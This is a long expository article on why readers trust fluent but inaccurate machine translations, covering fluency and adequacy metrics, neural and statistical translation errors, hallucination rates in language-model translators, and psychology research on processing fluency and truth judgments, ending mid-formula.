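# Why readers trust fluent but inaccurate machine translations

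## Fluency, adequacy and what a reader without the source can judge

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. People often use it because they cannot read the original, so they have no direct way to tell whether the translation is right, only whether it reads well.

Researchers use *fluency* to mean how well a translation reads in its own language, judged without the original, or *source text*. *Adequacy*, or accuracy, is how much of the source text's meaning the translation preserves. A translation can have one without the other. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, call fluent but inaccurate translations "misleading" because they can lead a reader to a wrong conclusion.

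How often a translation is fluent but inaccurate depends partly on the technology. Statistical machine translation, dominant until about 2016, assembled translations from tables of matching phrases and used a separate language model to pick the most natural wording. Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to produce the output word by word, basing each word on the source and the words already produced. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, can also translate, and they too generate text piece by piece. Neural output is more fluent than that of earlier systems, but Martindale and Carpuat note that it can be fluent and still unrelated to the input.

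### One sentence, four translations

Suppose the leaflet in a box of German tablets has the line *Die Tabletten nicht mit Milch einnehmen*. Here are four possible English translations.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | Do not take the tablets with milk. | Take the tablets with milk. |
| **Clumsy** | The tablets not with milk to take. | The tablets with milk to take. |

A reader who knows no German can tell which row each of these sentences belongs in, but not which column. The bottom row is visibly bad English, while nothing about the English in the top row favours one sentence over the other. "Take the tablets with milk" would be a perfect translation if the German sentence did not contain the word *nicht* ("not"). The reader can judge fluency from the English alone, but judging adequacy requires comparing it with the German.

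Readers have the same problem with the clumsy translations in the bottom row. They can see that a sentence is clumsy, but not whether it should contain "not". Someone who distrusts all clumsy output will reject a correct warning along with a wrong instruction, and will still have no protection against the wrong instruction in good English.

Outside knowledge sometimes helps readers spot an error. If the software had confused *Milch* with *Molch*, the English would be "Do not take the tablets with a newt", and almost anyone would notice the mistake. Context can help too. If the next line of the leaflet told patients to wait two hours after eating dairy products, "Take the tablets with milk" would look suspect. Without that line, general knowledge isn't enough to judge the instruction, since some medicines go well with milk and others do not. A translation that drops a "not" or swaps a number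 often still makes sense.

Martindale and Carpuat conclude that clumsy wording can lower a reader's trust immediately, while an error of meaning can do so only if the reader later discovers it.

### Where the terms come from

The distinction is much older than neural translation. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), an appendix to a US advisory committee's report on machine translation, named "intelligibility" and "fidelity" as the two major characteristics of a translation and called them conceptually independent. John B. Carroll of Harvard ran the experiment, using six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by humans and three by computer programs.

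Carroll had eighteen undergraduates who knew no Russian rate the intelligibility of single sentences on a nine-point scale, seeing only the translation. Fidelity was harder to measure. The students read a translated sentence, then a carefully prepared English version of the original, and rated how much the second added to or changed what they had understood from the first. A high score for this "informativeness" meant that the translation had low fidelity. Another eighteen raters, who could read Russian, used the Russian text instead.

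Averaged over a whole translation, the two scores were almost perfectly correlated: the translations that read better were also the more faithful ones. Single sentences did not always behave so well. Carroll (1966), in a fuller paper of the same title, prints several translations of one Russian sentence that between them fill all four cells of the table above. The careful English version was "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." These are the average scores from the raters without Russian, three for each translation:

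| Translation | Made by | Intelligibility (9 is best) | Informativeness of the original (high means unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| However, it is not every machine that is referred to as an automatic machine | human | 8.67 | 1.33 |
| However, each machine is far from being called an automaton | human | 8.33 | 5.67 |
| However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine | program | 7.00 | 2.00 |
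| However it far/far not each machine is called by the automatic/slot mach. machine | program | 2.67 | 7.33 |

The fluent but inaccurate line, which turns "not every machine" into "no machine", came from a published and supposedly careful human translation. The garbled line at the bottom is a less clear case, because raters who knew Russian gave it an informativeness score of only 2.33. They could probably recover its meaning from traces of Russian word order and idiom that meant nothing to the students.

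Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would be enough to evaluate a translation for practical purposes. As a precaution, he suggested collecting fidelity ratings too, in case some source of translations turned out to be particularly prone to lack fidelity. People now have much the same worry about neural systems.

Machine translation researchers began using the terms "adequacy" and "fluency" as a pair through evaluations sponsored in the early 1990s by the US defence research agency DARPA (then also ARPA). The agency was funding three research systems that worked on different principles and translated from different languages. One was Candide, an early statistical system from IBM that learned from Canadian parliamentary proceedings in French and English. In 1992, panels of professional translators graded the output. The panels were hard to assemble, had trouble reaching a consensus,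 and took an average of 26 minutes per passage. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried two quicker tests with nine "monolinguals", who used a five-point scale and needed about eleven minutes per passage for adequacy and four for fluency.

Later papers usually take their definitions of fluency and adequacy from *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994). To judge fluency, an evaluator decides whether each sentence reads like good English, without knowing whether the content is accurate. To judge adequacy, the same evaluator decides how much of the information in a professional translation is present in the machine's version. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes an adequacy test with the professional translation on the left, divided into fragments of mostly five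 to twenty words, and the text being tested on the right. The evaluator gives each fragment a score from one to five.

People with no knowledge of the source language rated the accuracy of translations in 1966 and again in the 1990s, but they could do so only because a translator had given them a correct version to compare. An ordinary reader has no such version and, like a fluency judge, sees only the machine translation.

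That position was less dangerous with the systems of the time. White (2001), in *Predicting Intelligibility from Fidelity in MT Evaluation*, examined the scores for 1,800 translations from the 1994 evaluation and found that where fluency was high, adequacy was high too, although the scores varied widely in the middle of the range. A reader in 1994 could therefore reasonably take good English as a sign of a good translation. White also imagined a system that returned President Bush's inaugural address whatever the input, which would score high on intelligibility and usually very low on fidelity, but real systems did not behave this way. How far readers can rely on fluency at any given time depends on the errors that current systems make.

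### Comprehensibility and believability

*Comprehensibility* is how well a reader can understand the translation without access to the original. It is close to fluency, but Popović (2020) distinguishes the two with examples in *Informative Manual Evaluation of Machine Translation Output*. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is fluent but makes no sense, while "All these experiment was carry out this year" is ungrammatical but clear.

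Rating scales have not always separated how well a sentence reads from whether it makes sense. Ratings at the upper end of Carroll's intelligibility scale depend largely on style and word choice, while those at the lower end depend on whether the sentence is coherent at all. The ARPA fluency test originally measured whether a sentence was well formed, but White and O'Connell report that by 1994 its designers had changed it to allow for meaning in context. Two studies of "fluency" may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

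In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) define believability as how likely a person who does not understand the source thinks a translation is to match the source's meaning. The judgment is a guess at adequacy, based on what the reader can see, such as the grammar and whether the content seems reasonable.

The examples come from neural translations of TED talks. "We need a human body. we should eat it" is fluent and wrong, but the annotators did not believe it, so it would probably fool nobody. Readers who rely on common sense can also reject good translations. The annotators disbelieved "I am the emperor of orange", which was accurate. In another talk, the speaker says that a fire destroyed film negatives but that the film *Sputnik* survived because its negative was downtown. One translation had "'putnik' was an interactive film". It lost nearly everything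 the speaker said but was still more believable than the clumsy "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched", which kept the main facts.

### Three kinds of reader

In this literature, a *monolingual reader* is someone who knows the target language but not the source language, even if they speak other languages. A *bilingual reader* knows both languages well enough to compare the texts and can judge adequacy directly. Many readers fit neither definition well because they know only some of the source language. On the tablet leaflet, a person who remembers a little school German may spot *nicht* and notice that the English has no "not". The same person might read *nüchtern einnehmen* ("take on an empty stomach") as advice to stay sober, because *nüchtern* can also mean "sober".

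People who know some of the source language can make up most of a study's sample. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington how well they knew Spanish. Sixty-three reported no proficiency, 353 some and 36 high. The participants saw the Spanish message beside its English translation, as people often do in a translation app, so even those who knew little Spanish had something to compare the translation with. The findings may not apply to web pages that show only the translation.

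### Perceived quality, trust and reliance

Studies record different reader responses to a translation. *Perceived quality* is how good the reader thinks the translation is. *Trust* is the reader's stated belief that a translation, or the system that produced it, is right. *Reliance* is acting on the translation, and *over-reliance* is acting on one that is wrong.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and other automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which trust guides but does not fully determine, because time pressure and effort also matter. They call the opposite of over-reliance "disuse", which means rejecting automation that would have helped, as when a patient ignores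 the clumsy but correct warning about milk.

The leaflet example shows how trust and reliance can differ. A patient alone in a hotel at night may doubt the translation but follow it anyway, for lack of anything better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the general point that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Another patient may be fairly sure the sentence is right and still ring a pharmacist. The second patient would report more trust on a questionnaire, even though an observer would see the first relying more on the translation.

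*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI research, recommends measuring trust with rating scales and reliance by observing behaviour, and warns against using one to measure the other. Studies of machine translation have used both methods. Martindale and Carpuat asked participants to rate their trust in the translation on the screen and in the system as a whole. Xiao and colleagues recorded whether participants thought a translation seemed correct, which of two pictures they matched to the message, how confident they were in that choice, and how willing they were to use the system again. The picture choice comes closest to measuring reliance. The study concluded that people without strong Spanish often relied on translations because they had no way to assess them, rather than because they believed them. It would have been hard to reach that conclusion from trust ratings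 alone.

A recurring claim in this literature is that readers react more strongly to clumsy wording than to inaccuracy. It goes back to a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, who had hypothesized that misleading translations would damage trust more. The claim is trivially true of readers who never learn about the error, because they can't react to it. A fair test therefore has to show readers the correct meaning at some point and then measure how much the error bothers them.

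The second claim is that readers act on fluent errors. To establish it, researchers must give readers a decision that has a right answer and show that some get it wrong because of what they read in the translation. Ratings cannot establish the claim, however many people supply them.

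## How translation systems produce fluent errors, and how often

Readers can act on a fluent error only if a system produces one, and the design of neural systems makes such errors likely. At each step of its word-by-word output, such a system calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary. (The units are usually fragments of words, but whole words make the procedure easier to follow.) Call the source text x and the translation y, with words y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

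p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of word number t given the source text and the words before it. The formula doesn't specify how much the source and the earlier words each affect that probability. If the source has no effect, every factor becomes p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), and the system becomes a language model that generates good English unrelated to the original.

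Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose the tablet leaflet warned against whey instead of milk, and the German word for whey, *Molke*, never appeared in the system's training data. The system has produced "Do not take the tablets with" and needs another word. "Alcohol", "food" and "milk" would all fit the English so far, while "carburettor" would not. The right choice among the words that fit depends on the German source, but the system has hardly any information about what *Molke* means. The probabilities might be 0.40 for "alcohol", 0.25 for "food", 0.15 for "milk" and 0.01 for "whey". A system that takes the most probable word will print "alcohol", and the finished sentence will look exactly as it would if the probability had been 0.99. The words that follow will tend to fit "alcohol", because it is now part of the text the system is continuing.

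Statistical systems modeled fidelity to the source and fluency separately. In the textbook version, they searched for the English sentence y with the highest value of p(x | y) × p(y), where x is the German sentence. By Bayes' rule, this is also the sentence with the highest p(y | x). Phrase tables supplied the first factor and a language model the second. If the table had no entry for *Molke*, the system usually copied the German word into the English, where any reader could see the error.

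### Where the source signal is weak

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two designs while the field was switching from one to the other. In one experiment, they built German–English systems of both kinds from five very different collections of text and tested each system on all five. The table shows how the systems translated *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), a line from the film-subtitle collection.

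| Training texts | Neural output | Statistical output |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |

The neural system trained on the Koran produced a good English sentence in the style of its training texts, but it had no connection to the German. Three of the four statistical systems trained on other material left German words in the output, and none of the neural ones did. The contrast has exceptions, since the neural output "Sughum gravecorn" is obvious nonsense and the statistical output "And you see" is a fluent error.

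The systems' BLEU scores showed the same pattern. BLEU, a standard automatic measure, rates a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human one. The neural and statistical systems trained on medical text scored fairly close to each other on medical text, at 39.4 and 43.5, but on legal text the neural system scored 3.9 and the statistical one 10.2. Koehn and Knowles concluded that neural systems outside their domain can "completely sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency". This was a severe test, because the domains they used were much further apart than, say, news and lectures.

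A shortage of training data has a similar effect. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on fractions of a collection of 385.7 million English words. With 1/1024 of the data, the neural system scored 1.6 and the statistical one 16.4. With a sixteenth, the neural system was slightly ahead, and with all of it, the neural system led by 31.1 to 28.4. The smallest neural system translated the test sentence "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish for "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". The system trained on a sixty-fourth of the data, about six million words, got nearly everything right but wrote *Estrategia siria* ("Syrian strategy") for "Republican strategy". A reader of Spanish who knows no English would find this error harder to catch than the first, because the rest of the sentence makes sense and mentions the right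 president.

Koehn and Knowles found that a neural system correctly translated 60.1% of words absent from its training data, against 53.2% for a statistical system of equal overall quality, despite neural systems' reputation for handling rare words badly. But the two systems made different kinds of errors. For a German clause meaning that the police closed in on a man, the statistical system left the verb untranslated ("police einkesselte him"), while the neural system gave a fluent but wrong translation ("police stabbed him"). The neural system also left out more of the source, an estimated 3,769 of 64,379 words, against 2,274 for the statistical system. On sentences of 80 or more word fragments, neural quality fell sharply because the translations were too short.

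Translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several partial translations as it works and picks the most probable one at the end. Koehn and Knowles found that considering more candidates eventually made the translations worse, so the probability a model assigns to a translation is an imperfect guide to its quality.

### Measuring the contribution of the source

Other researchers have tried to estimate directly how much of each prediction comes from the source and how much from the words already produced. A low source contribution should be a sign of a *hallucination*, their term for a severe error that is detached from the source. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes one such method, ALTI+, which looks for sentences to which the source contributed very little.

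*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) tested hallucination detectors on translations from a German–English neural system. The translations included 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors. Detectors that used only the model's internal signals worked well, but comparing the meaning of the source and the translation worked even better.

These results support the view that hallucinations are output detached from the source. They are less informative about small errors. The mistranslation "Take the tablets with milk" draws on the German for almost every word, so a detector that looks for low source contribution would probably miss it.

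### Counting fluent errors

Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, made an early attempt to count fluent errors automatically across many systems. They compared each output h with a human reference translation r and flagged it as "fluently inadequate" if it met two conditions:

fluency(h) > F and adequacy(h, r) < A

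F and A are fixed thresholds. For fluency, a simple language model estimated how predictable each word was from the four words before it. The method adjusted this figure for how common the word is in general, so that rare words alone would not lower a sentence's score. It then averaged the middle half of the results to limit the influence of outliers. The researchers set F at the point where 90% of human reference translations would count as fluent.

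For adequacy they combined two measures, and an output had to fall below the threshold on both. One was BLEU, which on its own would penalise a correct translation for using different words from the reference. The other, "bag-of-vectors sentence similarity", allowed for synonyms. It sorted words into clusters by similarity of meaning and treated the number of clusters, I, as the amount of information in a text. For a system output S and a reference R, the score is

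[I(S) + I(R) − I(S ∪ R)] / I(S ∪ R)

where S ∪ R is all the words of both sentences together. Take "kids sleep" and "children rest". Each has two clusters, and if the synonyms fall together the pooled words also have two, so the score is (2 + 2 − 2)/2 = 1. Two sentences with nothing in common would have four clusters between them and score 0.

To set A, the researchers paired reference translations at random and treated one of each pair as a translation of the other. They chose thresholds that would reject 99% of these unrelated pairs.

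They then applied the rule to 36 systems that translated Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian into English. Each language had three statistical and three neural systems. Of each three, one was trained on general data, one on only transcripts of TED talks, and one on general data before being adapted to TED talks. All of them translated the same 1,982 segments from TED talks.

Neural systems consistently produced more fluently inadequate output than statistical ones, and the gap was widest among systems with low BLEU scores. Even so, the worst of the 36 systems, the general neural system for Chinese, had a rate below 2%, or fewer than 40 segments. The general neural systems for Chinese and Korean had the highest rates. Adaptation to TED talks reduced the errors, much more for Chinese than for Korean. Lack of data can't fully explain the high rates, since the Chinese system had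 36 million general training segments and the Korean one 1.4 million. Martindale and colleagues point out that, of the six languages, these two differ most from English in structure.

One of the Chinese segments says that crow parents also teach their children such skills. The general neural system translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". The general statistical system produced "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?", which keeps the main point but doesn't mention crows. The neural system's sentence sounds like film dialogue, and film subtitles made up 11 million of its training segments.

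The 2% estimate is biased in both directions. The fluency score passes too much output as fluent. The researchers checked it against human judgments from WMT16, the 2016 round of the field's annual evaluation campaign. People had rated 57% of all the output as fluent, and 61% of the output that the score passed, so labelling everything as fluent would have been nearly as precise. The researchers therefore expected the true rate of fluently inadequate output to be lower than their estimate.

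The adequacy threshold has the opposite effect, because it catches only translations that resemble the reference about as little as a random sentence does. Compare "Take the tablets with milk" with the correct "Do not take the tablets with milk". If each word forms its own cluster, the similarity is (5 + 7 − 7)/7, or about 0.71, which is almost certainly too high to be flagged. So the study estimates how often a system produces fluent sentences with almost no relation to the source, but not how often it drops a "not" or swaps a number, which may be the errors that matter most to a patient reading a leaflet.

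The comparison between neural and statistical systems is more reliable than the rate itself. Neural systems had more fluent errors even though the scoring method may have inflated the statistical systems' count. The fluency score came from a language model much like those inside statistical systems, which might have made their output look more fluent than it was.

In an earlier count based on human scores, made while preparing their pilot study of trust, Martindale and Carpuat found 434 misleading segments among the 43,911 in the WMT16 submissions (0.99%). This method could in principle catch a missing "not", since people had judged adequacy. But many segments had only one fluency judgment, and raters may let good English influence their accuracy scores. The submissions also came from research teams competing on news text, conditions that suit a system better than unfamiliar kinds of documents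 would.

Even at a rate of 1% per segment, a long text can have a high chance of containing an error. If errors were independent, an article of 100 segments would have a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Errors probably cluster in difficult passages, so more articles would be free of them than this calculation suggests, while others would contain several.

### Language models as translators

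Most of these counts come from systems that are now largely out of use. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) write in *North Small Translate* that machine translation has "almost fully transitioned" to large language models. These models follow the same factorisation, except that x now includes an instruction to translate as well as the source text. They have far more training data and longer context, so the source signal is weak much less often.

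Older tests now reveal little about the errors current translation systems make or how the systems differ. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran leading language models on earlier collections of translation hallucinations and found rates at or near zero. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 22 systems within 7.87 points of one another on a standard Chinese–English test, and moved to finance, healthcare, law, and science and technology, where the differences should be easier to see. The WMT organisers came to a similar view. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), which covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, half of them with human evaluation, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

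Cohere ran into the same problem while training its model North Small Translate. After the first stage of translation training, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so the developers had to search for harder ones. Cohere measured this with automatic judging on its own material, counting whole documents rather than sentences.

Translation systems still make errors, but the kinds of errors have changed. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found hallucination rates well above 10% in some translation directions, mainly for languages with little training data and for translation out of English. Language models also failed differently from conventional systems, by using the wrong language, adding material or not really translating. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* describes additions by language models that are perfectly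 fluent and only partly detached from the source, so they are harder to detect than the endless repetitions of some older systems.

In a recent study, Wu and colleagues, several of them at Alibaba, tested 17 language models on their own benchmark and reported hallucination rates from about 33% to nearly 58%, with one small model at 84%. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, a trade-press report, covered the results under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board". The researchers had chosen sentences that tend to provoke errors, so the results don't show how often the models hallucinate in translation generally.

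The researchers had four commercial models translate each of about four million English sentences into one of 11 languages, producing some 16 million translations. Three other language models flagged any translation that at least two of them considered a hallucination. Professional linguists then checked and classified the flagged translations, leaving 5,435, or about one in 3,000 of the original translations. The 17 models were tested on the source sentences of those 5,435, so at least one model had already failed on every sentence in the test. In the unselected pool, the hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

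Many of the failures would also be obvious to a reader. The benchmark counts untranslated text, output in the wrong language, repetition and invented additions as hallucinations. Output in the wrong language made up 69.2% of the hallucinations collected from GPT-4o-mini and 66.8% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Someone who asks for Japanese and receives Chinese can see the mistake without knowing English. Additions are the type that can mislead readers. In one example, the speaker in the English source "got" a television box for upstairs, but in the Chinese translation the speaker bought it on Tmall, an online marketplace. Additions accounted for 68.8% of the hallucinations from Qwen3-Max, so the danger to readers varied a good deal among models that all hallucinated.

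The four categories behind the one-in-3,000 figure leave out ordinary mistranslations and omissions, so a fluent translation that dropped the word "not" would not count. The judges may also have missed some hallucinations. All the source sentences were in English, the 11 target languages have plenty of training data, and the 17 models date from 2024 and 2025. The figure suggests that dramatic failures were very rare under those conditions, but it is not a rate for fluent errors in general.

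Human evaluation of newer systems covers a wider range of errors. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the published annotations from WMT26, in which people marked 561,481 stretches of text as errors in the output of 48 systems and graded 49.1% of them as major. The annotators did not record error types, so it is impossible to tell from these data how many marks concern meaning and how many concern awkward language. Measuring how many of the errors people would miss without the source text requires experiments with readers.

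Even a finer classification would leave some uncertainty, because annotators may disagree about what counts as an error. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere trained a model to find errors using only human annotations, and when it barely improved, they suspected this kind of inconsistency. Having several people mark the same translations independently can show how much they disagree. Two of the data sets used in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) were annotated this way, in two or three separate rounds.

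For *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark hallucinations in 350,959 samples, split roughly equally across 38 language pairs. According to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the conference programme included a set of test cases for refusals, unwanted additions and hallucinations in translation by language models.

### Whether better English costs accuracy

Translation systems have become both more fluent and more accurate over the years. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) found that more fluent translations of the same segment tend to be less accurate, even though accuracy and fluency rise and fall together across a whole collection of texts.

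Accuracy and fluency can be positively correlated across a set of translations even if they trade off between translations of the same sentence. Suppose an easy sentence has two translations, one scoring 9 for accuracy and 8 for fluency, the other 8 and 9. A difficult sentence also has two, scoring 4 and 3, and 3 and 4. Across all four translations, the correlation is strongly positive because the easy sentence scores high on both scales and the difficult one scores low on both. But for each sentence, the more fluent translation is less accurate. The almost perfect correlation that Carroll found in 1966 came from averages over whole translations, so it does not contradict a trade-off within a sentence.

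The German farewell *Schönen Feierabend!*, for example, uses the word *Feierabend*, the time after work. An English speaker would say "Have a nice evening!", which drops the reference to work. "Enjoy the end of your working day!" keeps the reference but sounds odd.

Bayes' rule gives one way to explain the tension between fluency and accuracy. For a fixed source text x and a translation y, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y). Here p(y) measures how likely the translation is as English, and p(x | y) measures how likely the source is given the translation, which can serve as a rough measure of accuracy. If two translations have the same p(y | x), the one that is more likely as English must have the lower p(x | y).

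*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) proves mathematically that there is a trade-off between accuracy and naturalness, and demonstrates it on the systems submitted to WMT24. It also offers an explanation for a pattern familiar to developers, in which tuning a system to an accuracy measure such as BLEU at first makes its output more natural, but too much tuning can make it much less natural. A system with plenty of room for improvement can become both more accurate and more natural, as the neural systems of 2019 seem to have done when Martindale and colleagues adapted them to TED talks. The paper recommends plotting systems on two axes instead of ranking them by a single score, which can hide which quality improved while the other declined.

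Developers can also train for accuracy directly. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere used a language model as a judge to reward North Small Translate during one stage of training, partly to increase adequacy. Adequacy improved, but quality fell in a few languages with little training data, which they attributed to the judge's weakness in those languages. They needed another round of training to restore quality.

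## Why easy reading is taken as a sign of accuracy

Good English may lead patients to accept a translated instruction such as "Take the tablets with milk" for several reasons. The sentence is easy to read, and people tend to judge easy statements true. It has no mistakes that would make its source look careless. Patients may also have learned from experience that good English usually goes with a correct translation. Some may not believe the instruction and follow it only because they have nothing better to go on.

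Psychologists have tested several of these ideas using trivia statements in the participants' own language rather than translations. Martindale and colleagues collected believability ratings for translations. These ratings correlated at 0.94 with fluency and 0.73 with adequacy (1 would be a perfect match). Believability closely follows fluency, but the correlations don't show why. The raters were professional translators, who may react to awkward English differently from other readers.

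### Ease of processing

Psychologists use *processing fluency* to mean how easy something feels to take in. It differs from the fluency of a translation, though fluent translations will usually be easier to process. Schwarz (2020) separates influences on perception, such as how long words stay on a screen, from influences on working out what the words mean.

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) lists ways researchers have made text easier to process. One is to end a sentence with a word that readers expect from its beginning, as in "The hikers got lost when they lost the trail". A neural translation system chooses words that are probable given the words before them, so it is likely to produce easy sentences like this whether or not they are accurate.

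*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. In the experiment, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, with a standardised difference (d) of about 0.13, which means that a randomly chosen easy statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen hard one roughly 54% of the time, against 50% if colour made no difference.

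Even the small effect of colour contrast on truth judgments is now in doubt. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

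The effect of repetition is much better established. In 1977, Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of forty spoken statements. In a later session, the participants rated forty statements, twenty of them repeated from the first session, and gave the repeated ones higher ratings. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the difference between repeated and new statements at 0.37 on a scale much like Cohen's d. Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts.

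The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that repetition makes them easier to process, and people mistake that ease for truth. In a rival theory, repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory, so the statement seems to fit better with what people know. Either way, repetition is a poor model of reading a translation, because people usually read a translated sentence only once.

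Wording can affect how true a statement seems even when the meaning stays the same. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people judged rhyming aphorisms truer than versions that did not rhyme. "Woes unite foes", for instance, seemed more accurate than "Woes unite enemies". Two translations of one sentence might also differ only in wording, but the result may not carry over to them, because a clumsy translation has worse faults than a missing rhyme.

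People can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) first showed participants statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold". For some participants, the colour of the text made all the true statements easy to read and all the false ones hard to read. For others it was the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure claims shown in both the easy and the hard colours. The first group judged the easy-to-read claims true more often, while the second group favoured the hard-to-read ones. The training with colour also affected how participants judged repeated claims, although later experiments have not always found this transfer.

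Unkelbach concluded that people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two usually go together in everyday life. Reber and Unkelbach suggest a reason for this. A pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so people should meet the true figure more often than any particular false one and come to find it more familiar. This connection between ease and truth does not hold for machine translation, because a system can produce a wrong sentence that nobody has read before and that is still as easy to process as the right one.

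### What mistakes and accents suggest about the source

A grammatical mistake can make readers less likely to believe a sentence even when it is easy to understand. "All these experiment was carry out this year" takes little effort to read, but it suggests that nobody checked the text. Credibility researchers distinguish between the source of a message, the medium that carries it, and the message itself. Martindale and colleagues apply this to translation, where the source is the company that provides the software, the medium is the app or web page, and the message is the output.

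Studies of websites, weblogs and user-written answers treat grammatical errors as one of the features that may affect credibility. Translation adds a complication, because a reader who sees a clumsy sentence may blame the software, or may decide that the original author writes badly and is not worth believing.

Foreign accents offer a parallel in speech. An accent can make a statement harder to follow, and it can also prejudice listeners against the speaker. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tried to separate the effect of difficulty from that of prejudice. About thirty American listeners heard 45 trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can", from speakers with a native, mild or heavy accent. The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written, much as translation software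 passes on someone else's text. To make this clear, each listener had first recorded a few statements in the same way, without knowing whether they were true.

The listeners marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was at 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones, so an accent lowered the mark by about 5% of the line's length. In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told 27 people that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speech is less believable, and had them rate how difficult each speaker was to follow. This time statements in a mild accent scored about the same as those from native speakers (7.52 and 7.47), but statements in a heavy accent still scored only 6.9. Knowing about the effect seems to have helped the listeners correct for a mild accent but not a heavy one.

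Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, used nearly the same method with 65 students and found no effect of accent on judged truth (p = 0.83). They also found that adding background noise to a native speaker's statements made them harder to understand but no less believable, although these experiments had only 12 to 26 listeners each.

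Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, tested whether a foreign accent changes the effect of repetition on truth ratings. Sixty Italians heard statements from either twenty native speakers or twenty foreign speakers from 16 countries. If an accent makes speech harder to process, it should weaken the effect of repetition, but the effect was about the same in both groups. A separate group of listeners rated the foreign speakers less favourably on social traits, but this bias did not affect the truth ratings.

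The largest of these replications repeated a 2021 follow-up in which Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found that British listeners believed Polish-accented statements less, and that hearing the accent beforehand reduced the difference. In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments of Polish-accented English speech*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) used the same recordings with 216 people and published their plan in advance. They found no effect of accent or prior exposure on judged truth. They also found no effect on comprehension, so these listeners may have understood the accent too easily for the study to test the theory.

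Together, these results make it hard to claim that reading difficulty alone lowers belief by much. A clumsy translation may still lower belief because readers take it as a sign that the software is bad.

### Fluency as evidence

Trusting a fluent translation can be a reasonable inference. Let A mean that a translation is accurate and F that it is fluent. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fluent translation is accurate:

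P(A | F) = P(F | A) P(A) / [P(F | A) P(A) + P(F | not A) P(not A)]

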